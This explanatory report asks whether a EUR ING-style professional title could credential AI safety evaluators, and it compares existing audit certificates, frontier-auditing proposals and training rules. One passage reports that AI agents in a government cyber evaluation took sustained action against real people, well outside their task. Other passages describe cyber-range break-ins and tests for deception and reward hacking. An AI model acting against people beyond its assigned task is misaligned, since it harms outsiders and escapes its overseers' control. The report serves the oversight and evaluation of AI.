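# Could a professional title like EUR ING credential AI safety evaluators?

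## The EUR ING title, AI safety evaluators and the kinds of credential

EUR ING, short for "European Engineer", is a professional title that engineers place before their names. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, awards it to people with an engineering education and several years of practice. A committee in the applicant's country reviews each application first, and then a European committee does. The title has almost no role in national laws. Engineers do not need it to practise, and employers are free to ignore it.

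AI safety evaluators test the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or audit the safety practices of the companies that build them. They have no title comparable to EUR ING. During 2026 legislators, governments and AI companies came to rely on their judgement, and Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) describes them as "a new class of professionals". That September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Nobody appears to have proposed EUR ING as a model for such standards, but it is worth examining as a long-running case of a profession vouching for its own members across many countries with very little legal support.

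### A title for engineers who cross borders

The federation grew out of a congress in Constance in June 1949, where 340 engineers decided to set up an international organisation. According to Engineers Europe, the French and German engineers behind the project thought their shared field, technology, could create links between former adversaries. Associations from seven countries founded it in Luxembourg in September 1951. For most of its history it used a French acronym, FEANI, which it dropped in January 2023. It now brings together associations from 33 countries and represents about 6 million engineers.

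The title addresses the difficulty of comparing engineers from European countries that train them in different ways. In France the usual route is a state-accredited diploma five years after secondary school, while in Britain the profession itself awards the status that counts, Chartered Engineer, and takes account of work as well as study. An employer in Lyon who receives a British application cannot easily compare the two. In the guide to its register, FEANI (2000) held that "differing systems can coexist" and that each should be judged by the competence of the engineers it produces. According to the guide, the register had four purposes: to help engineers move between countries, to give prospective employers enough data about an individual's training, to encourage engineers to keep their skills current, and to document the variety of national systems.

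The wording of the first purpose has changed over the years. In 2000, the engineer was to carry abroad "a guarantee of ability". The 2013 guide has "a recognition of ability" (FEANI, 2013), and Engineers Europe's *What is the EUR ING Certificate* has "a guarantee of competence". The wording matters to anyone who relies on the title, because a guarantee ordinarily implies that somebody will take responsibility if it proves wrong.

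Under a 1988 European directive, a member state could require a professional from another member state to take an aptitude test or complete an adaptation period before it recognised their qualification. The European Commission (1994), answering a question from the MEP Christian Rovsing, took the view that a EUR ING holder should not normally have to do either, although the title did not itself count as a diploma under the directive. The Commission also called the scheme a model for other technical and scientific professions, such as chemists and physicists.

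According to Rovsing's question, there were more than 16,000 holders in October 1993. By January 2023 the register listed about 35,000. The counts are not quite comparable, because the first covers titles awarded and the second covers names on a list from which, under the 2013 guide, the federation moved most holders over seventy. Taken at face value, they imply net growth of about 650 a year across Europe. The register lists about six holders for every thousand of the 6 million engineers the federation represents. This low share is weak evidence against the title's quality, since most engineers never need to explain their training to a foreign employer, but it does suggest that the great majority can build a career without the title.

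EUR ING also builds on existing credentials. A British applicant must already be a Chartered or Incorporated Engineer, as the Engineering Council's *ENGINEERS EUROPE* explains, and applicants elsewhere have degrees that national bodies have long recognised. EUR ING gives holders of these different qualifications a common European title. AI evaluation has far fewer established credentials to build on, so a committee that wanted to copy the scheme would have to decide for itself what counts as good training for an evaluator.

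### What AI safety evaluators do

A recent test illustrates the work. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had built, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks without harming anyone. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the models to find, and its defences were stronger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the range took five months to design, build and secure, that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

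GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures measure what the models can do and are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test. Anyone who runs such an evaluation must know how to attack and defend a company network, keep an AI agent working for most of a day, and distinguish a model's success or failure from a fault in the set-up.

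Audit work is rather different. On 13 November 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, announced that some of its staff would spend six weeks on site at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will review the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The auditors therefore assess OpenAI's testing directly and its models only indirectly. If a company's test for deception never puts the model in a situation where it would gain by deceiving someone, a clean result is very weak evidence of honesty, and an auditor ought to notice the flaw. That takes experimental judgement and a willingness to question the OpenAI staff they work beside, while skill at breaking into networks would not help much.

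Evaluators work for four main kinds of employer:

- Government institutes. Britain established the AI Security Institute in 2023, and by the time of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology.
- Non-profit evaluators such as Transluce and METR. Both are among the four outside groups that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as its first assessors, the others being Apollo Research and Goodfire.
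- Commercial evaluation and audit firms, among them Irregular, which specialises in cyber tests.
- The developers themselves, whose internal teams run many of the tests that outsiders later review.

The last two groups may soon grow. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have told the White House that by 31 December 2026 they will each form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

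An evaluation's result can depend a great deal on the individual evaluator's choices, as two of these employers' tests of the same model show. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, using challenges on real software and hardware, found that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" class. Both results can be right, because the tests pose different problems. But a minister who had read only the first would be more alarmed than one who had read only the second, and there is no common scale for comparing them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports the same gap in auditing, where no standard yet defines a rigorous audit.

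### From certificate to licence

Credentials differ in what they establish and in what happens to a person who lacks one. People who write about AI use the terms for them loosely, and often say "accreditation" when they mean approving a person. It is clearer to use "accreditation" only for organisations and "certification" when a body finds that a person meets a standard.

A voluntary certificate is the kind of credential that needs the least legal backing. INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from Ireland's national accreditation body, lists welding, gas appliance installation and building energy rating as jobs for which people obtain certificates. A welder takes a test, a certification body confirms the result, and customers can ask to see the certificate. The certificate does not by itself stop anyone else from welding. An international standard covers the bodies that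 issue such certificates, and ISO (2026) describes certification under it as one way to provide assurance that an individual meets defined competence requirements. The standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve the intended result, and it classes a record of education and work experience separately, as a qualification. A body that checks only degrees and years of experience is therefore not certifying anyone in this stricter sense.

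A register adds a public list, so that clients can check a claim and the list's keeper can remove a name. In Britain the Association for Nutrition keeps a voluntary register of nutritionists, but people who are not on it may still call themselves nutritionists. "Dietitian", by contrast, is a protected title, which only qualified people may use. Under a British statute, anyone who uses it without registering with the health professions regulator commits an offence. A licence goes further, because a person may not legally do the work at all without one, as with driving a car.

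Accreditation is separate from this ladder. It is a finding by an official or recognised body that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. The firm that examines the welder may hold accreditation from INAB, which would mean INAB has found it competent to do so. The firm's accreditation and the welder's certificate are not interchangeable.

The word "protected" is ambiguous, because the law may guard a name or reserve an activity. A British nutritionist may not use the title of dietitian but may give much the same advice about food, so the statute mostly guards the name. Driver licensing reserves an activity, since unlicensed people may not drive on the road, whatever they call themselves. EUR ING has only the weaker kind of protection. Trademark law guards the name, which holders may use only "if lawful" in their country, according to the federation's own guides, and no engineering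 task is reserved for them. EUR ING is very close to a title without legal force, meaning one that no statute requires, reserves or attaches consequences to.

A scheme's name is a poor guide to the kind of credential it offers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by an advocacy group that testified at the hearings on California's bills, describes a new California law that creates an "AI Auditor Registry". Registration is a licence, because the law prohibits any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licences for audit organisations. Such licences would not settle who may work in those organisations.

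A EUR ING for AI evaluators would sit much lower down than either, and it raises two questions. The first is whether the procedure could pick out competent evaluators. The engineers' committees judge applicants against familiar kinds of degree and career, and AI evaluation has few of these so far. It may also be a mistake to expect one person to have all the competence needed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko of having audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team. If so, competence belongs largely to the team, and if a network attacker and a critic of deception tests held the same title, a client would learn little from it about what either can do.

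The second question is whether anyone would be safer for relying on the title if no law recognised it. Those six companies are due to choose an auditor before the end of the year, and the commitment, as Stan lists it, is only to "hire an external auditor". A company that wanted a good auditor could use a reliable title as a filter, but one that wanted a lenient auditor could ignore the title or look for the most accommodating person who held it. The two questions can also have different answers. If the procedure selected good evaluators but nobody paid attention to the title, it would do little harm and little good. It would be worse if the procedure selected poor evaluators and boards, insurers and ministers trusted the title anyway, because they might then stop asking how the evaluator had reached the result.

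## Existing proposals and certificates for people who audit or evaluate AI

No credential designed for evaluators of frontier AI appears to exist yet. Several organisations sell certificates in AI auditing or governance, but these mostly suit people who check ordinary business systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Britain is trying to build a profession with much the same focus. The plans that deal with frontier AI come from researchers and policy groups, and none has been carried out.

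The six companies' pledge to hire auditors has made the gap more noticeable. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and both companies would probably gain from stricter entry rules. They may still be right, since the pledge mentions no required qualifications for auditors.

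### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers AI assurance, the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. About 12,500 people in Britain work in this sector, and the government found the quality of what they sell unclear. Some hold certificates, but UKAS, the national accreditation body, had not accredited any of the issuers.

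The government considered three possible improvements. At a firm that tests recruitment software for bias, for example, professionalisation would mean that each employee earns a certificate or joins a register. Under process certification, an outside body would give a quality mark to the firm's testing procedure. Under accreditation, UKAS would assess the firm itself.

The government chose to start with the people, mainly because it thought the market too immature for the alternatives. Best practice in AI assurance is still emerging, so a quality mark for a procedure might suggest a consensus that does not exist. A firm that had earned the mark would also find it harder to change the procedure later. The mark could be slow and expensive to get. The government cited the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average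 and the cost has put many firms off. For accreditation, general requirements would be hard to write because assurance firms offer such varied services.

These reasons support personal credentials less than they seem to. If experts cannot agree on what a good bias test is, examiners will struggle to judge who performs one well. A competent person can at least change methods as the field develops, whereas a quality mark covers only the procedure that was assessed. The government partly accepted the difficulty. It judged that setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature and wanted a code of ethics and a skills framework first. Certification or registration would follow, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

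The government distinguishes professional certification, which gives people the chance to develop expertise in a subject, from professional registration, which assesses the skills, knowledge and experience they already have. EUR ING is closer to registration, because its committees review careers already under way.

The preparatory work went to a consortium of professional and standards bodies. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the consortium launched on 9 June 2026. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members include the national standards body BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The consortium's initial term is one year.

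BCS lists five workstreams. One will produce the skills framework, drawing on neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. Another will write a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process. BCS thinks people will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. Two more cover the information assessors need from their clients and data standards that work across borders. The last concerns the future of the profession, including whether to certify people or register them and whether to treat internal staff differently from outside auditors.

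By September 2026 the code, the framework and a map of information needs were still unfinished, according to *One year on* (2026), an announcement from techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group. The announcement also reported that the sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Nobody has yet decided who would judge applicants or what applicants would have to do.

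The plan also looks better suited to business systems than to frontier AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, worked with the government on what AI auditors need to know, and they found that every audit role required knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and particular sectors, while deep technical knowledge mattered most in technical assessment roles. That description fits an auditor of a bank's loan software better than someone who has to keep an AI agent attacking a simulated network for fifteen hours. The consortium's founding members do not include the AI Security Institute or any of the four groups that OpenAI named as its first embedded assessors, although it also has observers. A separate £11 million government fund covers highly capable AI, but it pays for new assurance methods and does not assess people.

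### Proposals for frontier auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for people who audit frontier developers. Its nearly fifty authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not every author necessarily endorses every claim in it. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the non-profit AVERI. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI promotes independent audits and aims to help set standards for them, but does not perform audits itself.

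Their third recommendation is what they call an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, although most of it would certify individuals. Everyone would start with a foundational tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Two of the suggested specialties, alignment and control, are particular to AI. Alignment concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and control concerns preventing harm from a model that does not.

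The endorsements would partly solve the problem of one title covering very different skills. A client who needed somebody to criticise a deception test could look for an alignment endorsement, and would not mistake a network attacker for the right person. EUR ING, by contrast, gives all holders the same title, whatever their specialty. A foundational tier might still be useful to an expert who has spent years attacking networks but has never written an audit conclusion that outsiders will rely on.

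People without the credential could take part in audits, but only in limited roles such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues want this partly so that newcomers can learn on the job. They also hope to recruit academics, including graduate students, who often have the technical skills already and could use the income. In frontier evaluation, however, the technical analysis is often the hardest part, so the credentialed lead auditor who is responsible for the audit might depend on the judgement of an uncredentialed specialist who is better able to find flaws.

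Brundage and colleagues assign the programme to "the AI evaluation ecosystem", but do not specify an exam, a period of experience or an issuing body. They separately propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke credentials. They also want someone to measure whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Although they do not present it this way, that measurement could help test whether credentials are useful. If holders of the same endorsement disagreed as often as people without it, clients would learn little from the endorsement. Agreement would not prove the holders right, since they might all miss the same problems.

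In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body to oversee the companies that audit AI. Developers would opt in and pay fees. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and then assign one to each audit, so developers could no longer pick a lenient one. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that Congress should make sure agencies can still oversee private auditors. Their plan is a policy memo, and creating a new federal body would presumably require legislation.

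Credentials for people could support the accreditation of firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organisation might earn accreditation partly through its credentialed staff, and a clearinghouse could use the same evidence when it decides whether a firm is competent. A European-style title for evaluators could serve as such evidence without having any power of its own. It would be one document in a firm's application, and the clearinghouse could decide how much weight to give it.

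Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes eligibility criteria that amount to something close to a credential. An independent non-profit would run a fund for assessors, who would need a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security, among other things. Of all these ideas, the required track record is closest to EUR ING's review of past practice. A record of real work is probably harder to fake than an exam result. But assessors often need a developer's permission to do the most valuable work, so developers would have some influence over who could build a record.

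Any of these schemes would have to judge people on methods that are still in dispute. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An exam can test whether candidates know about this problem, but examiners would find it much harder to mark candidates' solutions without having one themselves.

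### Certificates already on sale

Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot tell which AI auditors are able to do the work, and that an impressive LinkedIn profile does not show whether its owner has ever done any. BABL AI sells a certificate for auditors, so Brown is not a neutral source. But Fathom also concludes that existing credentials often prove very little, and that large companies rely on reputation and personal networks instead.

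The Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA), offered by the IT auditors' association ISACA, has the strictest entry rule of the certificates compared here. Candidates must already be Certified Information Systems Auditors or hold one of several internal audit or accounting credentials, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. Those who qualify through the other credentials must also have a role that focuses on IT audit or advice. All candidates then take a 90-question exam. A third of it covers governance and risk, including privacy, ethics and regulation, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*

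ISACA markets the AAIA to experienced auditors, but the certificate itself requires no more than two years of work experience, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations. Any further experience has to come from the older credential, and the experience behind an accountant's credential may have had nothing to do with AI.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) sets no prerequisites for its AI governance certificate, the AIGP, according to its *AIGP candidate handbook*. Anyone who passes the exam and pays the fees receives the certificate. According to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, candidates answer 100 questions in two and three-quarter hours, at a test centre or at home. Non-members pay $799. A newcomer to the field could pass by studying, and the certificate would then be fair evidence of knowledge but not of practical experience.

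BABL AI tests practice more directly. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) sets out five courses, on subjects ranging from machine learning to the statistics of bias testing, followed by a capstone project and an exam. The programme also has a code of conduct. *Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor*, the firm's description of its digital badge, gives the time needed in weeks. BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* quotes a manager at the retailer Target who was new to the field and felt able to audit algorithms after finishing. A satisfied graduate is weak evidence that the training works, but the quotation shows that the programme admits newcomers.

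*Going pro?*, a study of the field by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), mentions two further schemes. ForHumanity trains and certifies AI auditors under its own programme, much as BABL AI does. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) offers training and codes of conduct.

| Credential | Entry requirement | Assessment | Experience | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA (ISACA) | An existing audit or accounting credential | Exam of 90 questions | No more than two years required, apart from the older credential | Every three years, with 10 hours of AI learning a year |
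| AIGP (IAPP) | None | Exam of 100 questions | None | Every two years, with 20 education credits and a fee |
| AI & Algorithm Auditor (BABL AI) | Open to newcomers | Capstone project and exam | A project within the course | No term in the badge description |
| EUR ING (Engineers Europe) | An engineering education | Review by a national and then a European committee | Several years of practice | Register meant to encourage holders to keep their skills current |

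EUR ING committees check a candidate's record, which is not the same as competence, while the IAPP tests knowledge for the AIGP without considering the candidate's record. The AAIA requires both an exam and an earlier credential, but that credential may be in accountancy. None of the three AI certificates appears to require an experienced evaluator to vouch for the candidate after watching them work on real audits. A committee modelled on EUR ING's could add this requirement if it found enough people whose judgement it trusted.

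The AI certificates also prepare people for a different job from frontier evaluation. BABL AI's *Are you ready for the AI-powered future?* recommends the company's training to businesses that want to comply with the EU's AI Act or with ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and also mentions procurement specialists and venture capital staff. A course on business risk suits these customers, and a graduate should know how to check a hiring tool for bias. However, the graduate would not necessarily be able to tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the skill or because somebody set up the test badly.

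Fathom attributes the difficulty to a split between two communities. Traditional auditors understand independence, evidence and what it means to take responsibility for a written opinion, while technical researchers understand how AI systems fail. Through the AAIA, traditional auditors learn about AI. The foundational tier that Brundage and colleagues propose could teach auditing to researchers who have never worked as auditors. Teaching audit ethics to a good experimenter seems easier than teaching an accountant to be a good experimenter, but nobody appears to have tested this.

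### Who should issue the credential

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, published the study in July 2025. Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of credential would be beneficial, and many said it would help practitioners show clients the quality of their work. They disagreed on who should issue it, and many suggested their own organisation.

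The near-agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it comes from only fifteen people, at least some of whom had a stake in certification. The disagreement about issuers is probably more informative, since it suggests that a new scheme would face rivals immediately. EUR ING had an easier start in this respect, because the national engineering associations behind it already had some standing in their own countries.

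BCS also has an interest in the matter, because it recommends that AI practitioners register professionally, ideally with chartered status, and now leads the consortium that will advise on registration. BCS says in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations feature throughout the government's plan. The public seems to support its position. The Engineering Council's *Industry news* describes a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, which BCS used as the basis for a report. It found that 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should register, and half thought an independent body such as BCS should uphold the standards. But people can reasonably want a register without knowing who would run it well, so the survey is poor evidence for any particular issuer. BCS's interest doesn't make it a bad choice, since any institute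 suited to lead this work would probably have an interest in professional standards.

One way to deal with the rivalry would be to let several organisations issue certificates and have an official body check them. Most of Groves and colleagues' interviewees wanted support from government or a national accreditation scheme, and one proposed UKAS. BCS, ISACA and BABL AI could all certify auditors if UKAS found each of them competent. This would stop any one organisation from capturing the market by declaring itself the authority. UKAS would still need a standard to check the issuers against, and the consortium has yet to finish its skills framework.

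The interviewees broadly agreed that such a framework should cover technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each a person needs. Groves and colleagues recommend modular tracks, so that someone could show competence to assess AI in finance without claiming to understand social media. One interviewee also wanted separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. That might ease the concern, also raised in the study, that a certificate could come to mark its holder as inexperienced.

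Tracks for frontier AI would be difficult to keep up to date. Groves and colleagues note that frontier systems require different evaluation skills from older predictive models, and that certificates take a long time to develop properly. One interviewee wanted a credential general enough to stay relevant in a fast-moving field but precise enough to be meaningful. The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges show how hard that could be. An examiner using the ranges that preceded Zero Energy might have tested whether candidates could plant a suitable weakness and score a model's progress towards it. People who had passed would then have had to make sense of attacks that nobody had planned in the Zero Energy range.

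## Training, monitored experience and renewal

Candidates for EUR ING have to show that they have studied enough engineering and practised it for long enough, and holders have to show some recent learning to renew. There is no exam that could go out of date. The current rules took effect in January 2023 and appear in Engineers Europe's *EUR ING Standard for Professional Engineering Competence* (EUR ING SPEC).

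### The EUR ING standard

A candidate's engineering education should total at least 180 credits under ECTS, the European system for measuring student workload. A full-time year is 60 credits, so the minimum is three years of full-time study. Engineers Europe's *EUR ING Tutorial*, a manual for the committees, puts a credit at about 28 hours of work, or roughly 5,000 hours in all. The typical balance of subjects in the SPEC is 60% engineering, 20% mathematics, 10% natural sciences and 10% non-technical subjects such as law or economics. These shares are a guide, and applicants can combine courses from several programmes.

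Engineers Europe keeps a database of approved programmes, so applicants with a listed degree do not have to count credits. The database covers more than 14,000 courses, according to the Engineering Council. If a degree is not listed, the national committee can submit the programme for evaluation.

The experience required depends on the applicant's level of education, which the SPEC measures on the European Qualifications Framework (EQF), a scale for comparing qualifications across countries. The requirements have changed a good deal since FEANI's 2013 guide.

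| Education | Typical experience since 2023 | Minimum experience under the 2013 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Master's level (EQF 7) | 2 to 5 years | 2 years after a five-year degree |
| Bachelor's level (EQF 6) | 5 to 7 years | 4 years after a three-year degree |
| Shorter higher education (EQF 5) | 7 to 10 years | 15 years |
| No qualifying degree | 7 to 10 years | 15 years |

The word "typically" gives the committees some discretion, although a note on part-time work treats the lower figure in each range as a minimum. In 2013 a person without a degree had to work eleven years longer than a three-year graduate, compared with two or three years longer now. The old rules also had a separate route for graduates in mathematics or natural science, who needed eight years of engineering experience. The SPEC has no such route, so a physicist would presumably have to make up the missing engineering credits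 or apply as someone without a qualifying degree.

People without the degree take a career learning assessment, in which they describe what they have learned at work and on courses. British applicants answer questions about their competences in no more than 250 words each, according to the Engineering Council's *EUR ING Registration Applicant Guidance Notes* (2026). A PhD counts as professional research experience.

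The SPEC also lists six competences, from knowledge of engineering principles to "transferable skills" such as teamwork and ethical conduct. Engineers should aim for all six but do not have to achieve them all, and the mix can depend on their discipline.

A certificate lasts five years. To renew it, the holder must provide evidence of CPD, for which the SPEC sets a minimum of 100 hours over the five years. Courses, conference papers and committee service all count, as does "work-based learning", which can take place during routine work.

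According to Engineers Europe, people who obtained the title before 2023 are exempt from the renewal procedure. In Britain they still pay a renewal fee but do not have to submit CPD. The exemption covers nearly everyone who was on the register when the rules changed. The first certificates under the new rules expire in 2028, so nobody yet knows how strictly the committees will check.

### What "monitored" means

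The EUR ING rules do not require anyone to watch the engineer at work, though descriptions of the title often mention "monitored" professional practice. A British applicant submits a dated list of jobs and a signed letter on headed paper from the employer for each of at least the last three jobs. Each letter confirms the applicant's job title, dates and responsibilities. The Engineering Council does not consider CVs, and its guidance does not require the signatory to be an engineer or to have seen the work.

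The required documents vary by country. Inginiera Malta's *EUR ING* lists professional references and a CV, and the Maltese reviewers may also request an interview. But in both countries, reviewers check the work only after it is finished. According to Engineers Europe, the national committee's job is to certify that the applicant's information is accurate and authentic. FEANI's 2013 guide distinguished practical training during the degree, which a university "supervised", from later experience, which a recognised body "assessed and approved".

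Relying on an employer's letter works better for engineers than it might for AI evaluators, because some engineers have already passed a fuller assessment in their own country. The European committee accepts certain national registrations, including Britain's Chartered Engineer, as proof of sufficient experience. For them, the letter only adds details, whereas it would be most of the evidence for an AI evaluator.

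Financial auditing requires closer supervision. The EU's audit directive, in the chapter *Approval, continuing education and mutual recognition*, requires trainees to complete at least three years of practical training, two thirds of it with an approved auditor or audit firm. Their trainers must give adequate guarantees that they can provide this training.

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, has more detailed rules. Its trainees need at least 220 days of audit work, half of it on audits that company law requires, according to its *UK Audit Qualification*. Their supervisor must be eligible to sign audit reports, according to *How to apply for the Audit Qualification*. The *Audit Qualification regulations* also require at least 96 weeks in a firm of statutory auditors under appropriately qualified people.

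Auditors can also qualify without the usual education, but the conditions are much stricter than EUR ING's. The directive, as published by Better Regulation, allows a country to approve someone with 15 years of experience in finance, law and accountancy, or with seven years plus the supervised training. Either way, the candidate must pass the professional exam. EUR ING's career-learning route also starts at seven years, but requires neither an exam nor supervised training.

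Supervisors can be lenient or too busy to look closely, and they may pass on bad habits. But someone who has reviewed a trainee's work for two years will usually know whether the trainee notices mistakes, which a letter listing job titles and dates doesn't show.

### Competences for AI evaluators

A degree in machine learning might already satisfy the EUR ING rules. Engineers Europe's tutorial gives artificial intelligence and data management as examples of engineering subjects, and statistics as an example of mathematics. The European committee can approve a programme that the applicant's country does not regard as engineering.

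The harder problem is that no single balance of subjects suits all evaluators. Testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen requires far more biology than the SPEC's 10% for natural sciences. Evaluators who compare models on a dozen runs each need a great deal of statistics, which the tutorial lists as one of many mathematical topics. A list of approved degrees that served everyone would have to include computer science, statistics, security, biology and probably psychology, so it would exclude very few likely applicants.

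A list of approved employers might be more useful. ICAEW's trainees gain their experience with an "authorised training employer", and a committee for AI evaluators could similarly approve organisations that give trainees varied work and have experienced people to review it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the larger non-profits could probably qualify. But a handful of organisations would then control entry to the profession, and academics or freelancers might have no way in.

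EUR ING's six competences adapt more easily than its list of degrees. The right-hand column below is one possible translation.

| EUR ING competence | Meaning for an engineer | Possible counterpart for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and understanding | Engineering principles, based on mathematics and science | Machine learning, statistics and at least one area of risk |
| Engineering analysis | Using theory and practical methods to solve problems | Telling a model's failure from a fault in the test |
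| Investigations | Awareness of technical change and an interest in innovation | Designing an experiment that could prove a safety claim wrong |
| Engineering design | Knowledge of the technologies and standards in one's field | Building test environments that resemble real use |
| Engineering practice | Good practice with materials, components and software | Running dangerous tests without harming outsiders |
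| Transferable skills | Ethics, teamwork, leadership and communication | Independence, and reports that do not overstate the evidence |

A title for evaluators should not copy the rule that candidates need not achieve all six. A structural engineer can do good work without much interest in innovation, but an evaluator who cannot design an experiment can do little useful work. Safe conduct should also be required. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The evaluators had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and by October it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor evaluations in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

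Many of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed considered a solid foundation in data science and statistics critical, and one wanted people who could turn a legal requirement into a technical specification. Another had worked with data scientists from finance, where checking the reliability of statistical models is an established job, and found that their methods carried over to other uses of AI. This is some evidence that a good grounding in method remains useful in a new subject, but it comes from one person's account and does not concern frontier models.

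The interviewees may agree less about the skills needed than they appear to. Groves and colleagues found that interviewees who all regarded evaluation as part of the job defined it differently, and could identify no coherent set of activities that make up AI assurance. The interviewees also preferred teams of specialists to generalists. Specialty endorsements would deal with some of this, but a committee would still need to decide which skills every team member must have. Statistics and safe conduct seem the strongest candidates, because a mistake in either can spoil any test.

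### Supervised evaluations and confidential work

Days would be a poor measure of experience in AI evaluation, although auditors count them. According to Constantin, AISI needed months to build the Zero Energy range but only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. A trainee who helped build the range would have learned how to make a test that is hard for the right reasons, while one who joined for the four days might have learned mainly how to start a run and read the logs.

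Counting completed evaluations would make more sense. An evaluation might count as supervised only if the trainee was responsible for a named part of it and an experienced evaluator approved the design before the first run, read some of the raw transcripts afterwards and signed the conclusion. The supervisor would also write down what the trainee got wrong, because a record of only successes is hard to interpret. Real-time monitoring of the kind AISI has introduced could help, since the logs of what an agent did would probably also show how quickly the evaluator reacted.

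The first trainees would need supervisors. In auditing, a supervisor's authority comes from being eligible to sign audit reports, but AI evaluation has no equivalent status. A new scheme would have to admit its first members without supervised experience, perhaps based on published evaluations that others had reproduced. This would favour people whose employers let them publish.

Much of the most important work takes place inside AI companies and stays confidential. Evaluators could still supply the paperwork EUR ING requires, because a letter confirming a job title, dates and responsibilities need not reveal any secrets. But assessors would learn almost nothing from such a letter about the quality of the work. The British guidance makes no provision for showing confidential work to assessors, and a scheme for evaluators would need one.

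An assessor could sign a confidentiality agreement and read the candidate's work at the company. That would give the best evidence, but the company would have to agree, and it might refuse if the evaluator had criticised it. It might also hold back the most relevant parts. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, he said that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what the evaluators published, as Krywko reports. If companies applied the same rule to candidates' files, candidates with the most sensitive experience could be unable to show much of it to an assessor.

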